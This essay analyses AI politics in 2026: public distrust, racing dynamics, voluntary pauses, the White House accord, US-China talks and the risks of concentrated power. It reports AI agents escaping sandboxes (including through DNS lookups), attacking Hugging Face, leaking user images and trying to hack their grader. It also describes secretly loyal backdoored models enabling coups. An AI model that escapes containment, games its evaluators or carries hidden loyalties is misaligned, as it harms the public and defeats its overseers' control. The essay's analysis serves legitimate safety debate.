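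Violence is also a poor way to get rules, because it makes peaceful critics easier to dismiss and gives companies a defensible reason to tighten security and say less about their work.

### Accountability or misplaced anger?

Defenders of the backlash see it as a democratic correction, because a few executives are making decisions that could change everyone's life and people outside their companies have almost no say. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to the Gallup survey reported by Semafor. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's interest, and Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) describes similar distrust in Europe. Lundgren and Tallberg add that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and self-regulation,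 is the furthest from what people in their survey, including Americans, wanted. On this view, people block data centers because a local vote is one of the few powers they have.

Critics answer that the public is angry at the wrong things. Amodei partly agrees with both sides. He calls public concern "democratic accountability working as it should", and rejects the idea, popular in his industry, that AI merely needs better marketing. But he also sees hostility to data centers as largely "a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", and worries about concern turning into "formless anger and violence". His company needs many data centers, so he has an obvious reason to think that people who oppose them are really upset about something else.

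His claim that the bills stood for something larger is testable in principle. Amodei says AI companies should cover any rise in electricity prices that their data centers cause, and Anthropic has pledged to do so. If opposition fades in towns where companies keep that promise, people were objecting to their bills. If it stays as strong, his claim is probably right, although water use and noise would also have to be ruled out as reasons.

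Jobs are the obvious larger concern. Seven in ten Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, and nearly eight in ten told Gallup the same, while only 6% expected an increase. Pessimism this widespread could easily explain much of the public mood. But people can expect the country to lose jobs without fearing for their own, and self-interest alone doesn't explain several of the findings.

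Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who thought AI was risky were more likely to support regulating it, but they found no link between support and occupation. If people wanted regulation mainly to protect their own jobs, support should have been highest in the occupations most exposed to AI. The researchers suggest that worries about work are so common that they no longer depend on occupation. That is possible, but their occupational categories were broad and might have hidden a difference between, say, translators and electricians.

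Age doesn't consistently predict people's views of AI either. Quinnipiac found Generation Z the most pessimistic about jobs, but CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect losses. Young adults have become more worried about AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 55% of those under 30 were more concerned than excited, a majority for the first time. Young adults also use AI heavily, but Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that in the country as a whole, 34% of heavy users expect AI to be bad for the United States, compared with 46% of people who don't use it.

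For many people, the fear of losing work and the fear of losing control of AI probably can't be separated. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*. About as many Americans want the government to keep AI under human control as want it to protect workers, which suggests that Theusch is fairly typical. Job fears explain a good part of the public mood, but a government that dealt only with jobs would not address people's other fears about AI.

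### When anger has produced good rules

Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where opinion about regulation has reacted strongly to dramatic events. That history is a reason to doubt that public anger is reliably directed at the right target. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear plants, and for years it burned more coal than it otherwise would have needed to. Coal smoke kills far more people than nuclear power does, but without dramatic events.

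Public anger over medicines had a better result. In 1961 doctors discovered that thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The United States had largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to pass a drug bill, mostly to bring down prices, and it was close to failing when the scandal revived it. In 1962 Congress unanimously passed a law requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. The law didn't closely match the anger that got it passed, since the problem with thalidomide was safety rather than effectiveness. It was still a good law, because people who understood the subject had been working on the bill since before the scandal.

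If AI causes a disaster, legislators will probably do what Congress did in 1962 and turn to a bill that somebody has already written. Anthropic has one ready, which Amodei compares to the rules for aircraft. The bill would require companies to let a qualified outsider test their most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. This goes well beyond the state laws, and it is much closer to what most people say they want than a vote against a data center is.

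The proposal also comes from a company it would regulate. Rules that a rich company can easily afford to follow may keep out smaller competitors, and the company that drafts the tests has a head start in passing them. Amodei's draft includes safeguards against political favouritism and applies only above a certain amount of computing power, which would spare most small firms. Legislators, universities and critics of the industry can counter its remaining bias by having their own drafts ready before the public is angry enough to get one passed.

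## Have companies and rival governments held back when it cost them?

Until Congress passes a law like the one Amodei proposes, the pace of AI development depends mostly on a few companies and on the American and Chinese governments. The heads of several of those companies have said everyone should slow down. In 2026 they had repeated chances to do so against their own interests.

### Why companies that want to be careful still race

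Suppose two developers can each rush a new model or be careful, taking the time to test and secure it. The table shows how much one of them gains, on an arbitrary scale, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Developer rushes | 4 | 1 |

Each developer does better if both are careful (3 points each) than if both rush (1 point each). But each earns an extra point by rushing, whatever the other does, so two selfish developers will both rush. This collective action problem is called the prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't solve it, because each developer would gain by breaking its word even if it knew the other would keep its promise.

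The table scores winning by rushing at 4 on the assumption that it is better than sharing a safe outcome. A developer who fears that a rushed model could cause a catastrophe that would harm the developer too might lower that figure to 2. If the rival has a probability p of being careful, caution then scores 3p on average and rushing scores 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so caution is better when p is more than one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the result depends on how far the players trust each other.

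That trust is harder to sustain with more rivals. If one reckless company is enough to cancel the benefit of everyone else's caution, a developer with five rivals has to trust all five for its own caution to be worthwhile. Even if each rival is independently 80% likely to be careful, the chance that all five are careful is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the developer should rush.

Openness and a good example may be enough to get cooperation in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma requires enforceable rules. Executives who sincerely expect a catastrophe should see a stag hunt, while their investors, who can sell their shares at any time, may see a prisoner's dilemma.

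The historian Yuval Noah Harari says he has asked leaders of AI companies why they are moving so fast, and they tell him they can't trust their human rivals to slow down. When he asks whether they will be able to trust the superintelligent AI they are building, they say yes. Harari finds this strange, because people have thousands of years of experience with other people and almost none with such machines.

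The executives' partial answer is that a company can test its own model, look inside it and retrain it, but can't do any of this with a competitor's. That answer depends on the tests being reliable, and in the summer of 2026 several of them went badly wrong.

### Promises that depended on rivals

In July 2023 President Biden announced voluntary safety commitments from seven American companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some involved outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

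Biden followed this with an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

Companies also weakened their own promises. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. It disbanded the team within a year, and people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that the team had never received that much. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped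 the central promise of its safety policy, which was not to train more capable models unless it could be sure in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The company's leaders argued that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody.

The changes in 2025 and 2026 resemble a stag hunt, in which it makes sense to be careful only if others are. That may well be reasonable for each company, but it is dangerous for the group. If every developer's caution depends on its least careful rival, one reckless release lets all the others lower their standards.

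### The summer's escapes

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models in a sandbox, a digital environment meant to be cut off from the outside world. Thousands of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, found a way out. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They picked Hugging Face because it might have material that would help them complete the test (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut it down.

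Anthropic and Meta disclosed attacks by their own models at about the same time. Testers had given those models internet access, in some cases by mistake, so the models hadn't escaped. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Kahn reports that in a few of them, agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

The companies deserve some credit for disclosing this, because outsiders might never have learned of many of the smaller cases. OpenAI could hardly have kept an attack on another AI company quiet for long, though. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed warnings from inside the company months before the first attack, which is less to OpenAI's credit.

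OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. When the company announced the pause on 18 August, it had restarted part of the work but was still holding back its largest planned run, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu Xiaojie 刘晓洁, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

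The timing made the pause expensive. Liu notes that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue had grown to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion, and investors were disappointed that it was falling further behind Anthropic. Some people online suspected that the pause was marketing, or that "paused for safety" would become a convenient excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and nobody outside the company could check.

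The repairs didn't prevent another OpenAI agent from getting out of its sandbox on 20 September, while it was working on an information-search task. The sandbox blocked ordinary internet access but let the agent look up the numerical addresses of websites, and the agent found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through these lookups. OpenAI again stopped running its most capable models, and said it wouldn't resume training until it had confirmed the repair and carried out its own attacks on the system to look for other gaps.

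OpenAI showed real restraint in these pauses, and it gave something up to make them. But a company whose models have just attacked strangers has plenty of selfish reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits and frightened customers. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back before anything had gone wrong.

### Amodei asks everyone to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published about a week before the September escape, Amodei (2026) called for pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face.

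The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei thought that was because they weren't yet very capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

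Amodei thinks that delaying critical levels of AI capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time well. He accepts the objection that a pause in 2023, when people first proposed one, would only have led companies to the same dangers a little later, without understanding them any better. Models then could barely act on their own, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models were capable of deception and cyberattacks, so researchers had something to study.

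His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help, since some agreements of this kind could be illegal.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

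Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step and asked governments to require it of others. This step required the least sacrifice of the three. It reveals some secrets to outsiders but doesn't slow anything by itself. It is still useful, because the other two steps won't work if nobody can tell who is cheating.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards, warned against concentrating AI in a few hands, and said that pacing didn't mean an end to innovation. A company can agree that everyone should slow down without giving anything up, as long as nobody has proposed when or by how much. Still, non-binding announcements helped the groups in Tavoni and colleagues' climate experiments, and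 favourable replies might help AI companies in the same way if they are facing a stag hunt.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration preferred voluntary arrangements. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, the administration agreed a framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in early August but kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers.

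On 29 September Trump and six executives signed a public document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips. The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

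1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

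The accord is more specific than the promises of 2023, and a company that followed it faithfully would probably notice an escape sooner. But it created no new legal requirements, and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The people who wrote it acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

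The signatories disagreed about what the accord meant. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to the president's leadership, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. If that view prevails in Washington, the accord could do harm by giving Congress an excuse not to write the law Amodei wants.

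Signing probably required little change from the six companies, because they already had safety teams and most already worked with outside testers. They may have to change more later if somebody holds them to what they signed. American regulators can punish companies for deceiving customers, so a company that advertises independent audits and doesn't carry them out takes a legal risk. This enforcement is weak, and it depends on regulators under a president who has said the industry should police itself.

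### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, which means getting it to reliably do what those responsible for it intend. He also said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

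Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company might extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable.

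Anthropic delayed training its latest AI model over safety concerns 11 days after its shares began trading, following a record share sale that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026). A newly listed company usually tries hard not to disappoint its shareholders. Of all the steps companies took in 2026, this delay is the best evidence that a company will voluntarily hold back when it costs something.

Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic makes up most of the lost time because its other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

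In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect if the company keeps to it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. It would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the model to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In his November essay, Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock found that 60 days would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. This is well short of the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September.

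The two sets of estimates agree partly because they rely on the same model of something nobody has yet seen. If AI speeds up research less than the model assumes, keeping the newest AI out of research for a while would buy even less time. But days of delay don't fully measure the effect of what Anthropic did. If the company's six weeks of security work made its next model harder to steal, that benefit remains even if the company later catches up completely.

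Within hours, OpenAI responded with *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman. The essay argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The limits would evolve, and Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, remarked that it was a pity Altman didn't know anyone who could do something about it. That is a little unfair, since OpenAI had stopped training twice that year. But a limit that can rise, with nobody named to decide when, would be very easy to comply with.

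| Step in 2026 | Cost to the companies | Who could enforce it | What other companies did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Weeks of work on its best models | Only OpenAI | Anthropic called for pacing after the first |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Some secrecy | Only Anthropic | Five others promised outside audits in the accord |
| White House accord | Little so far | Almost nobody | The signatories agreed to keep meeting |
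| Anthropic's training delay | Six weeks on one model, over 100 staff moved | Only Anthropic | OpenAI proposed limits the same day |

The companies that took the steps requiring the most sacrifice did so alone, and others joined only in steps that required little. People in either version of the game would do roughly the same if they weren't sure what the others would do.

### Who should set the pace?

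Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that a race to the bottom is under way, but he doesn't think the companies should manage it. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to put off selling shares to the public. Altman did put off OpenAI's public sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu writes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

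Karpf is most persuasive about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the law requires them to. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic paid them what it pays its own engineers, they would have a lot to lose by annoying it. If somebody else paid them much less, they would soon want jobs at Anthropic. He thinks they would more likely resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books until Enron collapsed. He would rather see regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission use the powers they already have.

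Anthropic's record supports part of this criticism. In February it dropped its promise to stop training, and in November it delayed training, so the company itself decided both when the promise was too great a burden and when restraint was acceptable. But Amodei wants the government to regulate the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks for a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, pacing and a speed limit on AI-driven research. The government would be able to block a model during training as well as before release. He also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A company that only wanted to look responsible would be taking quite a risk by asking for this.

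The case for voluntary steps is that they change what other companies do even before there is a law. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. Journalists and customers sometimes have a similar influence. A practice may also be easier to write into law once a few companies have shown it can work.

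This is plausible, since companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. The evaluators are perhaps the best example, because about 17 days after Anthropic accepted them, five other companies promised outside audits. But the accord doesn't give auditors the access an employee has, and the Hugging Face attack may have mattered more than Anthropic's example did. The main evidence for Amodei's theory also comes from Amodei himself. The mechanism probably works best for practices that demand little of a company and appeal to recruits, and worst for going more slowly than a rival, the practice that matters most here.

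The two positions are therefore less opposed than they seem. Voluntary steps can show what is possible and make a law easier to pass, but Karpf is right that they can't replace one. Whether the evaluators deserve trust will depend a good deal on whether they can report unfavorable findings without losing their access.

### The case against slowing

Some people think companies shouldn't hold back at all, most commonly because of China. Amodei wants to slow down but rejects a complete stop because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym, he says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic's six-week delay shortened that lead by the full six weeks, the lead would shrink by between an eighth and a quarter.

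But if the AI Futures Project is right that the six-week delay sets progress back by only 2 to 3 days, it also shortens the lead over China by only that much. Critics can't consistently call a delay useless because companies make up the time and also dangerous because China gains six weeks. A delay long enough to matter for safety would shorten the lead more, so the objection about China is much stronger against a year-long delay than a six-week one.

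Another reason is that people would die during a delay whom AI could have saved. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented all of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to about 60 million deaths. If the same delay lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive now. If it lowered the chance by half a point, it would save about 40 million, and going ahead would be better.

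Someone who thinks the danger is tiny, or that an extra year wouldn't reduce it, should therefore oppose slowing down. So the two sides disagree mostly about what safety researchers could achieve in that time, and differ much less in how much they care about sick people.

A third reason is that a slowdown may increase the power of the companies that agree to it. In its November essay, OpenAI argued that competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentrated power. In most industries, the law treats leading companies that agree to produce less as a cartel. This is a good argument against letting a few executives set the pace in private, but a weaker one against a public rule that applies to everyone and that courts can review.

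Another worry is that if companies slow one stage of training but keep buying chips and improving their methods, the next model might be a bigger jump than it would have been, and bigger jumps are harder to prepare for. Lifland's group proposes avoiding this problem by limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research. That would slow the whole process, but companies would have to give up far more.

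### The United States and China

Amodei seems to think that the right choices could make the risks very small with only a modest role for international agreements. Lifland disagrees, because he thinks that people would need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe and that the American lead is much shorter than that. If he is right, restraint by American companies won't be enough unless China slows down too.

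Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington on 25 September with few breakthroughs, but they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). Their governments also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and senior officials were due to discuss AI's dangers and benefits again by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries would speed up work on communications for military crises.

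A hotline could help prevent retaliation for an accident. If a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face got into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have trouble telling an accident in an American laboratory from an attack by the American government. American officials could quickly explain what had happened, but that would help only if the Chinese believed them, and a government that had ordered an attack would give the same explanation.

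The channel requires almost nothing of either side, and neither has to give up anything it is building. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline after the Cuban missile crisis but didn't limit their long-range missiles until years later. Nobody knows whether governments will have as much time to agree on limits for AI.

Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected closer cooperation. Xi's statement was easy to make, and Chinese developers have gone on building more capable models, so it isn't evidence that China would accept limits. But the American government has done little to find out whether China would.

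The United States and China each restrict what the other can buy. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but has made exceptions when there was money to be made. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not its best, if the government received 25% of the revenue. Since August 2020 China has required licences to export several AI technologies, including the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses. That gave Beijing a say in whether TikTok's Chinese owner could sell the app to Americans.

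Export controls are a poor example of restraint. They cost the country that imposes them some sales, but they are meant to keep technology from a rival, and they leave the country's own developers free to go as fast as they like. Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip controls while it negotiates. Keeping them could help if a longer lead gave American companies time to be careful, or if China wanted chips badly enough to accept inspections in return. It could also convince Chinese leaders that talk of safety is a way to keep China behind. The outcome depends largely on whether the United States uses its lead to slow down, and at the time of the summit its president was promising to speed up.

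Lifland proposes that the United States act first by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. This treats the race as a stag hunt, in which each side will cooperate if it expects the other to, and the United States would use some of its lead to find out whether China will. The risk is limited because the pause would end if China kept going, but it would use up a lead of only 6 to 12 months, and negotiators have rarely agreed on anything so difficult in that time.

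## If AI obeys those who direct it, can they be trusted with the power?

Supporters of a slowdown want to give researchers time to produce aligned AI. Even if the researchers succeed, everyone else will still have to worry about the intentions of the people directing the AI. An obedient AI would carry out a cruel order as faithfully as a kind one. Its makers could train it to refuse some orders, but they would decide which ones.

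Most ordinary people behaved fairly well towards strangers in the pool experiments. But that may offer little protection, because only a few people will direct the most capable AI, and they won't be a random sample. Suppose one adult in a hundred would take over a country if they could, and that such people are ten times as likely as others to reach a position where they can. They would then hold about 9% of those positions. If five people had the opportunity, there would be a 38% chance that at least one was willing to take it.

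### Who gets to the top

Tom Davidson guesses that anyone who seized power would probably be self-obsessed, with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). He gives no evidence for this in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. His guess sounds right for someone who would stage a coup, but research on ordinary positions of power has less dramatic findings.

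*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled studies of psychopathic traits and leadership. People with more of these traits were slightly more likely to become leaders, and slightly worse at leading. The correlation with becoming a leader was below 0.1, so these traits explained less than 1% of the variation in who became one. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020) measured the personalities of American students and checked how much power they had at work more than a decade later. Selfish, combative people had gained about as much power as others, because their aggression helped them but their bad relationships held them back.

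What a job offers also affects who wants it. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang paid Indian students according to the dice rolls they reported. Students who reported suspiciously lucky rolls were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues ran a similar test in Denmark for *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019) and found that honest students were more interested in public service. Corruption is rare in Denmark, so dishonest people have little to gain from becoming officials. Control of very powerful AI would be worth far more than any bribe, so it would attract people who want power for its own sake unless rules limited how they could use it.

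### Does power corrupt?

Some of the most famous evidence that power corrupts is poor. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford, and ended the experiment after six days because the guards had become cruel. Thibault Le Texier examined the experiment's archives for his paper *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) and found that the experimenters had coached the guards in how to treat the prisoners.

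Later experiments were tidier, but their results often failed to replicate. For *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to remember either having power over someone or being powerless, then to draw an E on their own foreheads. Those who remembered having power were nearly three times as likely to draw the E facing themselves, so that it looked backwards to everyone else. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people ignore other points of view. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) repeated a different experiment from the same paper with students at about 20 universities and found practically no effect.

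Research on wealth, which people often treat as a kind of power, has also produced conflicting results. Paul Piff and colleagues (2012), in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, reported that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off pedestrians. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop later put misaddressed envelopes containing money through Dutch letterboxes. Rich households returned the envelopes more often than poor households did, apparently because the poor households were short of money.

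Experiments that give people real control over others' money are more convincing than those that ask them to remember feeling powerful. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total earnings, and they did this more when they had more followers and more options. Leaders who had scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of having more power. The sums were modest, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in a government.

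Brazil's federal government used lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, 2011) used the audit results to show that mayors who could run for re-election stole 27% less than mayors who had reached their term limit. Part of the gap might exist because second-term mayors knew better how to steal, though the researchers tried to account for experience.

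It is therefore uncertain how much having power changes people's characters, but there is good evidence that people behave worse when they don't have to answer to anyone. Advanced AI could free a leader from having to answer to anyone by replacing the people whose cooperation the leader now needs.

### The people who can refuse

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Army commanders wouldn't fire on fellow soldiers to defend the elected government, which fled. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and a general strike shut down the city's transport, electricity and water. He gave up within five days.

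Kapp needed thousands of people who had no particular loyalty to him, but a ruler with AI administrators, AI-run power stations and robot soldiers wouldn't need them. People can also use their freedom to refuse badly, as military commanders did in 1920 when they refused to stop the coup. AI that upheld the constitution against everyone, including the people directing it, might have protected the government better than those commanders did.

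*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI that controls dangerous weapons can allow for the human disobedience that mattered in the nuclear crises. Military leaders will want to replace people with AI because it is faster and may be cheaper, and operations may then become too complicated for people to supervise. The paper suggests that each country might demand that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. The demand is odd but sensible, because a country has good reason to fear an opposing army that can't hesitate.

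### How a small group could take over

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe three ways AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Their *AI-enabled coups* focuses on heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

The most straightforward case is open loyalty. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys the president, perhaps simply because it works better. Nobody needs to plan a coup at that stage. But if the president later gives an illegal order, the people who might have refused it will already have been replaced.

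An executive at an AI company could make a model secretly loyal to them, so that it behaved normally in every test while serving their interests. If that model helped to build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on. If the army later bought robots that ran on the model's successors, the robots could all turn on the government at once. Testers would have trouble finding the loyalty because they wouldn't know what circumstances would trigger it.

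A group could also keep the best AI to itself. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company a few months ahead might briefly have the equivalent of millions of excellent strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while everyone else had much weaker AI. It could use them to gain political influence and military technology until a coup became possible. An elected leader with the same advantage might be able to seize power without violence, by finding legal pretexts, discrediting opponents and weakening the courts.

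Coups are a risk even in rich democracies with strong institutions, though the most obvious objection is that they almost never happen there. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. The attempt failed partly because many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and robot soldiers wouldn't have that reluctance.

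A better objection is that several of these steps would take time and be hard to hide. An army can't replace its soldiers in a week. The leading American developers are also close in capability, so a company trying to take over would face opponents with nearly equal AI. Davidson and colleagues' worry about exclusive access is therefore strongest if a small lead can quickly become a large one, or if a government takes control of all the leading projects.

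The proposed safeguards are fairly ordinary. Companies would train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single official could command all of it. These measures would work best if governments adopted them before armies depended on AI and anyone in power had a reason to object.

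A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out another danger. Someone attempting a coup would have to trust AI with a great deal of power and couldn't easily use people to control it. If the AI were less obedient than the plotter thought, it could keep the power for itself.

### Losing power without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it from them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

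1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well because people vote, buy and protest, and also because all three depend on human work and thought.
2. AI will become a better and cheaper substitute for that work, and competition will push companies and governments to use it.
3. Once they depend less on people, they will have less reason to serve them.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others. For example, people without wages have less money for political campaigns, and a government that doesn't need them is less likely to protect their incomes.
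5. People could therefore lose their influence for good, even if no AI set out to take it.

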